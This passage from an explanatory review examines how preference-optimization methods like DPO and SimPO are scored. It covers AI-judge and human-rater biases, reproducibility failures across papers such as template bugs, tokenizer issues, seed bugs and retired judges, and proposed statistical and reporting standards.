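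Length is one likely source of disagreement between AI judges and human raters. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when people rated a pair as a tie but judges didn't, the judges picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. However, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored long responses slightly less than people did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI judges also favor vague and sycophantic responses more than people do.

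Preference optimization may make shared biases worse. When an AI judge has labelled the training data, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, a method that learns the labels well also learns that judge's mistakes. Any later judge with similar biases will then overrate that method more than one that learned the labels less well.

### What human raters get wrong

Corrections based on human labels move the judge's result towards what the raters prefer, including their mistakes, many of which resemble the judges' own. *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators often preferred longer responses too, as much as 85.6% of the time when rating relevance in Hindi. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), agreement with the user's existing beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer, and controlling for length substantially changes model rankings based on crowdsourced votes. If raters and judge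 favor long responses to the same degree, PPI won't correct that bias.

Voters on public websites may not read the responses they compare. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a site where the French government collects votes on chatbot responses, warns that some users may skim and judge by length, tone or formatting. Response speed can also influence their votes, although it has nothing to do with the text.

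Factual errors are a particular problem because raters can miss them. The DPO paper gives an example from a dialogue dataset in which people had marked the better of two responses to each prompt. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", they had marked "11" as the better response. The DPO model wrote a rambling reply that included the right answer, nine. GPT-4 preferred "11" and called it accurate. Measured against the human label, GPT-4's verdict would have counted as correct.

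Researchers can reduce such errors by hiding which method wrote each response, collecting several ratings per pair and asking experts to check facts. Several ratings help only with random mistakes, because a majority vote keeps any bias that most raters share. They also cost more, and a fixed budget usually gives a more precise estimate of the overall win rate if each pair is rated once and more pairs are rated. In the DPO study, 272 ratings of different pairs would have given a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with about 3.4 for two ratings per pair. The second ratings were still useful because they showed that the raters agreed on only 65% of pairs.

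## Reproducing published scores

Human labels can show whether a judge was right about a set of responses, but not whether another team would get the same score for the same model or method. Several teams have rerun DPO and SimPO, usually to compare them with their own methods. Some of their scores match the originals to within a point, while others differ by more than the leads most papers claim.

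### Four levels of reproduction

| What researchers do | What they reuse | What a matching score shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescore saved responses | The responses | The judge and the scoring code give stable results |
| Regenerate responses | The released model | The model performs as reported, and its first set of responses wasn't unusually lucky |
| Retrain with the authors' code | The code and training data | The result doesn't depend on one lucky training run |
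| Reimplement the method | Only the published description | The method works without undocumented details of the original code |

Working through these levels in order helps locate the cause of a mismatch. If rescoring gives the published number but regenerating doesn't, the prompts or generation settings probably differ. If regenerating also matches but retraining doesn't, the cause is in the training. A team that starts by reimplementing the method and gets a low score can't tell which step is responsible.

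An even cheaper check is to recompute the win rate from the judge's saved verdicts, which doesn't require running a judge. AlpacaEval saves these verdicts in the same folder as the model's responses, according to the copy of its manual on Ecosyste.ms. Anyone with that file can do the check, which would catch mistakes in arithmetic or copying.

Most of these checks depend on what researchers release. Meng and colleagues shared many of their trained models and a preference dataset of about 62,000 examples on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Other projects are harder to check. In May 2024, a user of the alignment-handbook, a collection of training code that Hugging Face maintains, reported that they could not find the released weights for the handbook's comparison of KTO, IPO and DPO.

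### One public model, several scores

The simplest test uses public models before any further preference training. Meng and colleagues scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct as starting points for their experiments, as did Wu and colleagues. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025), which combines parts of several DPO variants into one method, also gives a starting score for Llama 3. The table also includes results from Song and colleagues, who compared greedy decoding with sampling. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

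| Source | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues | 26.0 | 22.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | 24.0 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 12.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 22.9 | – | – | – |
| Song and colleagues, greedy | 26.8 | 23.5 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Song and colleagues, sampled | 29.2 | 18.4 | 13.0 | 12.6 |

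The training is the same here, so the gaps must come from the evaluation, including random variation in the sampled responses. Song and colleagues deliberately changed the generation settings. Wu and colleagues used the same settings as Meng and colleagues, yet their AlpacaEval score is 2.0 points lower for Llama 3 and 1.9 points higher for Mistral. Because these gaps go in opposite directions, readers can't convert one paper's scores into the other's by adding a constant.

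Luck could explain gaps of 2 points. Given the variation between runs that Song and colleagues measured for most models, two single runs would differ by at least 2 points about 11% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the whole range from 26.0 to 22.9, since three runs would spread that far only about 4% of the time. The length adjustment doesn't seem to be the cause, because the raw win rates for Llama 3 also differ (25.3 and 23.6).

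The Arena-Hard scores agree much more closely. All three teams used greedy decoding there, and their scores are within 1.2 points of one another for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Mistral. This suggests that much of the disagreement on AlpacaEval comes from how the teams sampled the models' responses.

The starting score also affects how large an improvement looks. Zhao and colleagues report that their method raised Llama 3 from 22.9 to 51.7, a gain of 28.7 points. With a starting score of 26.0, the gain would be 25.7 points.

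### DPO on Mistral

Once training is involved, the disagreements can get much larger. Wu and colleagues retrained the rival methods on the preference data that Meng and colleagues had released, and both teams searched for good settings. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral, Meng | Mistral, Wu | Change | Llama 3, Meng | Llama 3, Wu | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
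| Before training | 17.1 | 19.0 | +1.9 | 26.0 | 24.0 | −2.0 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 20.3 | −6.5 | 40.3 | 40.2 | −0.1 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 21.4 | −5.9 | 41.1 | 40.3 | −0.8 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 19.4 | −5.1 | 33.1 | 38.3 | +5.2 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 22.3 | +2.0 | 35.6 | 35.9 | +0.3 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 24.0 | −0.5 | 28.5 | 31.6 | +3.1 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 30.2 | −1.9 | 44.7 | 43.8 | −0.9 |

DPO's score on Llama 3 is almost identical in both papers. On Mistral it differs by 6.5 points, and DPO's improvement over the starting model shrinks from 9.7 points to 1.3. SimPO comes first both times, but IPO moves from last place to third.

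Three methods' Mistral scores fell by more than 5 points, while the others changed by 2 or less. A different judge or different generation settings would probably have shifted all the scores in a similar way, so the cause is more likely to be in the training. The Arena-Hard scores also suggest this, because the two teams' scores for the starting model differ by only 0.3 points, but DPO has 16.3 in one paper and 13.4 in the other.

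Gupta and colleagues report a third score for DPO on Mistral, 22.0. They followed the same recipe for the training data, sampling five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and ranking them with PairRM, but they generated new responses. They used the DPO settings published with SimPO's code. Since one team got a low score with the original data and another got a low score with new data, the data probably isn't the reason for the low scores.

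One possible reason is that the starting models changed. Wu and colleagues write that they had to retrain SimPO because of recent updates to both public models. These updates may also have hurt DPO, though this is a guess. Researchers could narrow down the cause by having the same judge score the original DPO model, which is still public, and a newly trained one. If the original does clearly better, the training must have differed, but if they score about the same, the evaluation is the more likely cause.

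A low score for a rival method makes a new method look better. The abstract of *AlphaPO* claims a relative improvement over DPO of 15% to 50%, and the 50% comes from Mistral, where AlphaPO scores 33.0. The improvement over the original DPO score of 26.8 would be 23%, although combining scores from two papers is risky for the reasons above. Such scores also spread to other papers. *ξ-DPO* gives exactly the same DPO and SimPO scores on Mistral as Wu and colleagues, so it presumably copied them.

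### Template errors and doubled tokens

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. If a prompt lacks these markers or has extra ones, the model may give a worse answer to the same question.

In February 2024, a user of Hugging Face's alignment-handbook reported a "major bug" in which the scripts for SFT and DPO didn't apply the template. A model trained this way would first be used with the template during evaluation. Another user reported in March that the handbook's Constitutional AI models, which learn from feedback based on written principles, didn't reach their published MT-Bench scores. Both issues were still open in June 2024. These user reports don't prove that every model trained with this code had a problem, but a bug in shared code can affect many papers. SimPO's code builds on the handbook,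 according to SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*. Wu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues also used the handbook for training.

Llama 3 has a less visible problem. Its prompts should begin with exactly one token that marks the start of the text, but some begin with two:

1. The chat template turns the conversation into a string that already begins with the start token.
2. vLLM, a program for generating responses quickly, passes this string to the tokenizer, which converts it into tokens.
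3. The original Llama 3 tokenizer leaves the beginning as it is, but the updated one sometimes adds a second start token.
4. The model receives a prompt with an unfamiliar beginning, which can change its response.

SimPO's released Llama 3 models use the original tokenizer. Evaluating them with the updated tokenizer could change the score without producing an error message. Researchers can check for this problem by tokenizing one prompt and counting the start tokens.

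### Changing software and models

Updates to the evaluation code can also change a score. According to SourcePulse, reproducing SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 results requires version 0.6.2 of the alpaca-eval library, because later versions work differently. The manual on Ecosyste.ms gives a command that installs the newest code from the project's repository, so two people who run it a month apart may get different versions.

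Access to models can also change. In May 2024, a contributor reported that the alignment-handbook's automatic tests were failing because Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 now required users to request access. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording the exact version of every library, tokenizer and model, and by saving copies of the files they used.

### Seeds that had no effect

Li found a bug that made results look more reproducible than they were. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has a component called DistributedSampler, which orders the training examples and divides them among GPUs. It has its own seed, which defaults to 0. Li's code didn't pass the training seed to this component, so every run used the same order.

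The order of examples matters more in preference optimization than in pre-training, because the weights start from an existing model instead of random values. With the order fixed and no other randomness in training, runs with different seeds produced identical models. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% on GSM8K with all three seeds, which a paper could have reported as a standard deviation of zero.

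Li fixed the bug and trained the 1.5B models again with three working seeds:

| Method | Before the fix | Scores with new seeds | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 53.98, 55.19 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.01, 52.16, 52.54 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 48.90, 51.33, 53.22 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 48.22, 49.43, 49.58 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

The methods' ranking stayed the same, but DPO and SimPO had both scored higher before the correction than with any of the new seeds. The fixed order of examples may have happened to raise their scores.

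The bug may also have affected Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants, with five seeds per variant. For 12 of the variants, Li reports that all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, which suggests that they were copies of one run. But every variant's accuracy has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points across seeds, which is hard to reconcile with copied runs because identical models with greedy decoding should give identical answers. If the runs were copies, the significance tests for those 12 variants relied on one training run each instead of five.

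Li warns that other studies that use distributed training probably have the same bug. The bug is easy to detect, because two runs with different seeds should almost never end with exactly the same loss.

### When a judge changes or disappears

Even if researchers fix all these problems, they cannot reproduce the 2024 scores exactly at any of the four levels, because OpenAI has shut down the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as the judge. They can only recompute the scores from saved verdicts.

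Replacing a judge with a later version can change both the scores and the ranking of the methods. Meng and colleagues graded models on MT-Bench with both GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo. In the Mistral-Base setup, GPT-4 Turbo's grades were about 1.5 points lower on average. The nine trained models differed by only 0.6 points under GPT-4 Turbo, so changing the judge affected scores more than changing the method did.

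In the Mistral-Instruct set-up, SimPO had the highest score when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, at 6.6. When GPT-4 was the judge, SimPO scored 7.6, behind four of the eight other methods, and SLiC-HF and IPO scored highest at 7.8. Differences of 0.2 points on 80 prompts are weak evidence about the methods, but if a paper had used only one of these judges, its choice of judge could have changed which method it reported as best.

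### The price of an open-weight judge

No provider can withdraw an open-weight judge, but its scores aren't comparable with the older ones. Zhao and colleagues used both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B to judge seven methods on AlpacaEval 2, after training each for one epoch, or one pass through the data. According to their paper, the two judges agree with people about equally often (68.5% and 67.5%), but their length-controlled win rates are far apart:

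| Method | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RainbowPO | 48.1 | 61.4 | 13.3 |
| SimPO | 48.0 | 61.9 | 14.0 |
| DPO | 38.0 | 55.5 | 17.5 |
| KTO | 35.6 | 55.9 | 20.3 |
| IPO | 34.8 | 52.7 | 17.9 |
| CPO | 31.9 | 53.3 | 21.4 |
| ORPO | 22.9 | 48.4 | 25.5 |

A score of 48% is tied for the best result under one judge and is the worst under the other. Still, 18 of the 21 pairs of methods rank in the same order under both judges. The order of RainbowPO and SimPO depends on the judge, but their scores are less than a point apart under both.

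The gap between the best and worst methods is about 25 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 14 with Llama-3-70B, so the size of a lead also depends on the judge. Neither judge is neutral, because GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained models' responses with its own and Llama-3-70B judges models from its own family.

Researchers can connect old results with new ones by scoring the older methods with the new judge. For the seven methods in the table, that takes 5,635 comparisons and no retraining, as long as someone saved the responses.

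### Does SimPO's lead over DPO hold up?

Individual scores vary a lot, but SimPO has a length-controlled lead over DPO in all of these papers. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 results by starting model and by the reward model that ranked the training responses.

| Starting model, reward model | Source | DPO | SimPO | Length-controlled lead | Raw lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, PairRM | Meng and colleagues | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
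| | Wu and colleagues | 20.3 | 30.2 | 9.9 | 14.2 |
| | Gupta and colleagues | 22.0 | 29.7 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3, PairRM | Meng and colleagues | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| | Wu and colleagues | 40.2 | 43.8 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| | Gupta and colleagues | 39.2 | 42.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3, ArmoRM | Wu and colleagues | 51.9 | 55.6 | 3.7 | −1.2 |
| | Gupta and colleagues | 47.2 | 51.7 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| | Zhao and colleagues, 1 epoch | 38.0 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
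| | Zhao and colleagues, 3 epochs | 43.7 | 48.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2, ArmoRM | Wu and colleagues | 70.4 | 72.4 | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| | Gupta and colleagues | 67.8 | 73.7 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

SimPO's lead on the raw win rate is much less consistent. It is large on Mistral, but on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 it is mostly below 2 points and sometimes negative. On those two models, SimPO seems to win about as often as DPO while producing shorter responses. In the results of Gupta and colleagues and the one-epoch results of Zhao and colleagues, SimPO's responses are 7% to 13% shorter than DPO's on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but longer on Mistral.

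These results are good evidence that SimPO's length-controlled lead wasn't a fluke, but the papers aren't fully independent. Two of the later teams reused SimPO's generation settings, and all three used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. All three proposed methods that build on SimPO, so they had little reason to look for the best version of DPO. With Llama 3 and ArmoRM, DPO's score ranges from 38.0 to 51.9 even though the teams followed nearly the same recipe. That range is wider than any of SimPO's length-controlled leads.

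Longer training also helped DPO more than SimPO. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training for three epochs with some further tuning raised DPO's score by 5.7 points and SimPO's by only 0.4, which halved SimPO's lead. Zhao and colleagues say SimPO's authors also observed that SimPO rarely benefits from more epochs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ideas from several methods by adding them to DPO one at a time, and averaged the change over both judges and both win rates. Dividing the reward by response length, as SimPO does, raised the score by 1.8 points. Adding a target margin, SimPO's other main idea, lowered it by 0.7. A modified form of the rejection sampling used in RSO added only 0.1 points, although in 2023 human raters had chosen RSO's responses about twice as often as DPO's. The 2023 result could still be correct, because the task, the model and the sampling procedure were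 all different.

DPO's original advantage over PPO has held up less well. The two 2024 studies that tuned PPO carefully both found that it outperformed DPO. Their results show that DPO doesn't outperform every well-tuned PPO model. They don't show that the original scores were wrong, because the studies used different models and data than the 2023 experiments did.

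## Proposed standards for statistics and reporting

Another team can check a score only if the researchers report how they got it. Researchers, conferences and government institutes have proposed reporting rules, most of them since 2024. The rules cover error margins and judges fairly well, but give much less guidance on how to compare training methods.

### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers were drawn from 46,114 published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. GPT-4o mini narrowed them down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445.

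The 16% of papers that report uncertainty is an approximate figure. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer for about 76% of papers. But even if the true share were twice as high, most papers would still not report uncertainty.

The figure may also not apply to preference-optimization papers. Bean and colleagues counted papers that propose benchmarks, not training methods, and only 17.1% of those benchmarks used an AI judge for any scoring. The preference-optimization papers in earlier sections aren't a random sample, but their reporting varies widely. Some give error margins only in an appendix or only for some of their win rates.

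### Error bars for large and small samples

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends giving a standard error with every score, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions a test needs. The usual error formulas assume that the average of many scores roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on this assumption when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

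If a model wins 20 out of 20 comparisons, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%. For a win rate of 41% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the two methods differ by less than 0.1 points. The choice of method therefore matters little for the main chat benchmarks, but a lot for sets of 20 or 30 human labels.

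Arawjo built a free Python package, evalstats, that chooses a suitable statistical method automatically. Its defaults come from simulations of small tests. It reports 95% intervals, compares models on the same items, corrects for the number of comparisons, and groups models whose results are statistically indistinguishable. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which researchers compute by repeatedly resampling their data.

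Researchers also need to say what their error margin covers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on similar questions. The expected score is less certain because its estimate depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. They estimate it with a regression that explicitly models differences between questions, and they tested this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Arawjo notes that their analysis covers only right-or-wrong scores, so graded preferences like AlpacaEval's would need a different version of it.

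### Government guidance

Three public bodies published non-binding guidance on evaluations in 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of its guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March and described adoption as voluntary. According to Arawjo, the draft calls for confidence intervals.

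In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This advice for outside evaluators, which still linked to NIST's first draft, recommends using the same scoring criteria and judge for every model and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Evaluators can hold prompts and generation settings constant for a controlled comparison or adapt them to each model to find out what it can do, as long as they record what they changed and why. In a comparison of training methods, this would allow a different temperature for each method.

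The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also recommends that evaluators disclose the judge's version and prompt, the tested model's temperature, to what extent people checked the automated scores, and any conflicts of interest.

One of the post's examples suggests that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not really differ because their intervals overlap. That conclusion is right for 100 questions, but a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap, as AlphaPO's lead over SimPO was.

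### Rules for judges, opponents and training

The government guidance is mainly for people who test finished models. Researchers who compare training methods need additional rules.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a checklist for authors since 2021. It includes questions about whether they report error bars, for example across random seeds, and whether they explain how they chose their training settings, but they can answer no.

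For AI judges, Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a corrected score with an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo considers some such correction mandatory, however well the judge agrees with people, and suggests that papers report:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and configuration
- how the researchers developed the judge, and on which data
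- how they sampled the items for human labelling
- who the raters were and how often they agreed with one another
- the squared correlation between the judge and the raters
- the correction method, the corrected result, and how many human labels it is worth.

For the choice of opponent, researchers can follow the recommendations of Don-Yehiya and colleagues from the earlier section on comparison models.

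Li addresses differences in training code with OXRL, which puts 51 methods in one codebase. The methods share the code for loading models, preparing data, training and evaluation, so researchers can add a method by writing only its loss function. Li also specifies the statistical tests and releases the configurations and raw outputs.

A shared codebase removes many accidental differences between methods, but a mistake in it, such as the bug that made different seeds produce identical models, can affect all of them. Shared settings can also be unfair, as with SimPO's unusually low beta. Li mainly tests mathematics with known answers, so researchers who want to compare chat win rates would have to add prompts and a judge.

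### What the proposals cover

| Problem | What the proposals recommend | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent | A direct match, or a medium-strength comparison model with its informativeness (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Whether later papers should keep the same comparison model |
| Tuning budget | An explanation of how authors chose the settings (NeurIPS) | How much effort to spend on rival methods |
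| Generation settings | The temperature and prompts (Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute) | Whether to test several temperatures |
| Training seeds | Error bars, for example across seeds (NeurIPS); five runs per DPO variant (Li) | A minimum number of runs for other studies |
| Judge version | The exact version, prompt and configuration (Arawjo) | What to do when a provider retires the judge |
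| Human labels | At least 30 random labels per condition, and a correction (Arawjo) | How many labels a claim about a small lead needs |
| Aggregation | Corrections for multiple tests, and groups of tied models (Arawjo) | How to average gains, and when to allow "up to" claims |
| Released outputs | Raw outputs and configurations (Li) | Which files every paper should release |

The lack of a rule on tuning budgets is probably the most serious gap, because poorly chosen settings can make a method score worse than the SFT model. It helps if authors explain how they chose their settings, but they could do so truthfully and still have searched 64 combinations for their own method while copying DPO's settings from another paper. A simple improvement would be to list the number of training runs for each method, the values tried, and the prompts used to choose among them. It would also help readers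 judge how much picking the best run has inflated a score.

The rules are also difficult to combine. When evalstats uses human labels to correct a judge, it can't yet include repeated runs, so it can't produce one interval that accounts for both the judge's bias and the variation between seeds. Arawjo also leaves win rates to future work, though researchers could probably work around this by entering each verdict against a fixed comparison model as a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

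Advice conflicts on how much data to release. Li released every output, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues released about 900,000 verdicts, which lets others recompute the results. The Canadian institute recommends holding back part of each test set, because developers may otherwise train on it, deliberately or not. Researchers could do both by releasing everything for one set of prompts and only the scores for another.

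### A complete version of one claim

Suppose an abstract states that "our method improves win rate by 12% on average". The figure comes from testing two base models, A and B, against the same comparison model. On A, the win rate is 25% with DPO and 29% with the new method. On B, the rates are 50% and 54%, respectively. The relative gains are 16% and 8%, which average 12%, but the absolute gain is 4 percentage points on each model.

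With more experiments, the researchers could replace the claim with this one:

> We trained our method and DPO five times each on two base models, with equal tuning. After correction with human labels, our method won 54.0% of direct comparisons on model A (95% interval 50.7 to 57.3) and 51.5% on model B (48.2 to 54.8). Only the result on model A is statistically significant.

The paper itself would supply the details, all of them invented here:

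| Item | Details |
| --- | --- |
| Opponent | DPO, trained from the same SFT model on the same preference pairs |
| Shared comparison model | A: SFT 18%, DPO 25%, new method 29%. B: SFT 41%, DPO 50%, new method 54% |
| Tuning | 16 combinations of settings per method and base model, compared on 500 separate prompts; no best value at the edge of the range |
| Generation settings | Temperature 0.7 for both methods, the best of five values for each on the separate prompts; top-p 1; at most 2,048 tokens |
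| Training seeds | Five new seeds per method, with every result in the appendix |
| Test prompts | 5,000 per base model, with a different 1,000 for each pair of training runs |
| Judge | An open-weight model, with its exact version and prompt; each pair in both orders; ties count as half |
| Judge's win rate | A: 55.0% (52.5 to 57.5). B: 54.0% (51.5 to 56.5) |
| Length | New method's responses 3% longer; length-controlled win rates 54.7% and 53.6% |
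| Human labels | 800 random pairs per base model, with the methods' names hidden; a second rater agreed on 76 of 100 pairs |
| Correction | PPI++, with a squared correlation of 0.25 between judge and raters |
| Aggregation | One test per base model, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.37 and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.025; no average |
| Released files | Models, code, responses, verdicts and human labels |

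Each pair of runs has its own prompts, so the spread between the five results reflects the choice of prompts as well as the training seeds, the sampled responses and the judge's verdicts. Reusing the same 1,000 prompts would have hidden the variation between prompts.

The judge alone gives the new method a significant lead on both models. The human labels confirm that lead only on A. They don't show that the method fails on B, since the interval there still includes a win rate of almost 55%. These results support a weaker conclusion than "12% on average", but other researchers can use it to decide whether to try the method.

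### The cost of more training runs

The complete version needs 84 training runs, 64 for tuning and 20 for the final comparison. Gupta and colleagues needed about 18.4 GPU-hours per run for models of this size. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes, all 84 runs would cost about $4,600. Training each method five times instead of once accounts for only about $880 of this.

Human labels may be the greater burden. The 1,600 first ratings would take 64 volunteers if each rated 25 pairs, as in the DPO study, and the second ratings would take eight more.

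Smaller experiments can be much cheaper. Li completed about 240 short training runs on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in about 235 GPU-hours, which comes to roughly $700. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of eight losses took 651 GPU-days, or about $47,000 at the same price per GPU-hour.

Researchers can also train fewer methods more times with the same amount of compute. Meng and colleagues trained nine methods in four set-ups, for a total of 36 final models. With 32 runs, they could have trained SimPO and DPO four times each in every set-up. That would have given much better evidence about SimPO's lead over DPO, but none about the other seven methods. If a paper's abstract makes a claim about DPO, researchers should probably use more of their runs for that comparison.

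### Who can meet the standards

Strict rules would favor well-funded groups. A university team may be able to afford five training runs of a small model, but not five runs of a 70-billion-parameter model or several hundred careful human ratings. If conferences rejected every paper that lacked repeated runs or human ratings, they would lose some good ideas and leave more of the field to large companies.

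One proposed standard is to match the claim to the evidence. A team with one run per method can still publish the result, as long as it describes a difference between two trained models and not between two training methods. The Canadian institute similarly thinks disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. The international network considers it an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources count as good practice.

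Most of the reporting rules take little effort to follow. Stating the judge's version, the number of tuning runs or the formula for an average requires no extra computing. Sharing work also helps small groups, who can reuse released verdicts or add a loss to an existing codebase instead of retraining every baseline from scratch.

### Tests as ritual

Another objection is that researchers would run statistical tests mechanically and treat a p-value below 5% as proof. Arawjo partly shares this concern and puts intervals and effect sizes first, but keeps p-values in evalstats because many journals and conferences expect them.

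A routine statistical method can also be the wrong one. Arawjo had a small model sort 120 support tickets using eight different prompts, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate small tests. The highest-scoring prompt in these tests was suboptimal 43% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and even after a correction for the 28 comparisons between prompts, at least one interval missed the true difference about 90% of the time.

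With the evalstats defaults, this happened only 0.6% of the time. However, 20 tickets were rarely enough to reach any conclusion. The package ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of draws with 20 tickets and in 97% with 80. A good method can show that a test is too small, but researchers still have to collect more data.

### Checklists and changes in practice

Authors can also fill in a checklist without changing how they work. The 16% that Bean and colleagues found is discouraging, because they covered NeurIPS, which had been asking about error bars since 2021. But it is weak evidence about the checklist. The figure combines six conferences and includes papers from before 2021, so the share at NeurIPS could have risen.

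Researchers may also follow a rule without solving the problem it is meant to address. Under some guidelines, they should report how closely an AI judge agrees with human raters. They can report high agreement and then run statistical tests on the judge's uncorrected scores, but false positives are common in such tests even when agreement is high. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming.

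Rules that require authors to release data are harder to satisfy superficially than checklists. An author can tick a box for "error bars" without explaining what they cover. A file with every prompt, response and verdict lets readers compute the error themselves, check for ties and try another judge. It doesn't reveal training runs left out of the paper, so authors would still need to report how many there were.

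There are few signs yet that the newer statistical methods have spread. Arawjo searched the full text of the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for "prediction-powered inference" and found only ten results. Two widely used commercial evaluation tools, Weave and promptfoo, gave no error margins. Most of the government guidance is less than a year old, so it is too early to call it a failure. Repeating Bean and colleagues' review on papers from 2025 and later, with separate counts for each conference and for papers on training methods, would better show whether practice is changing.
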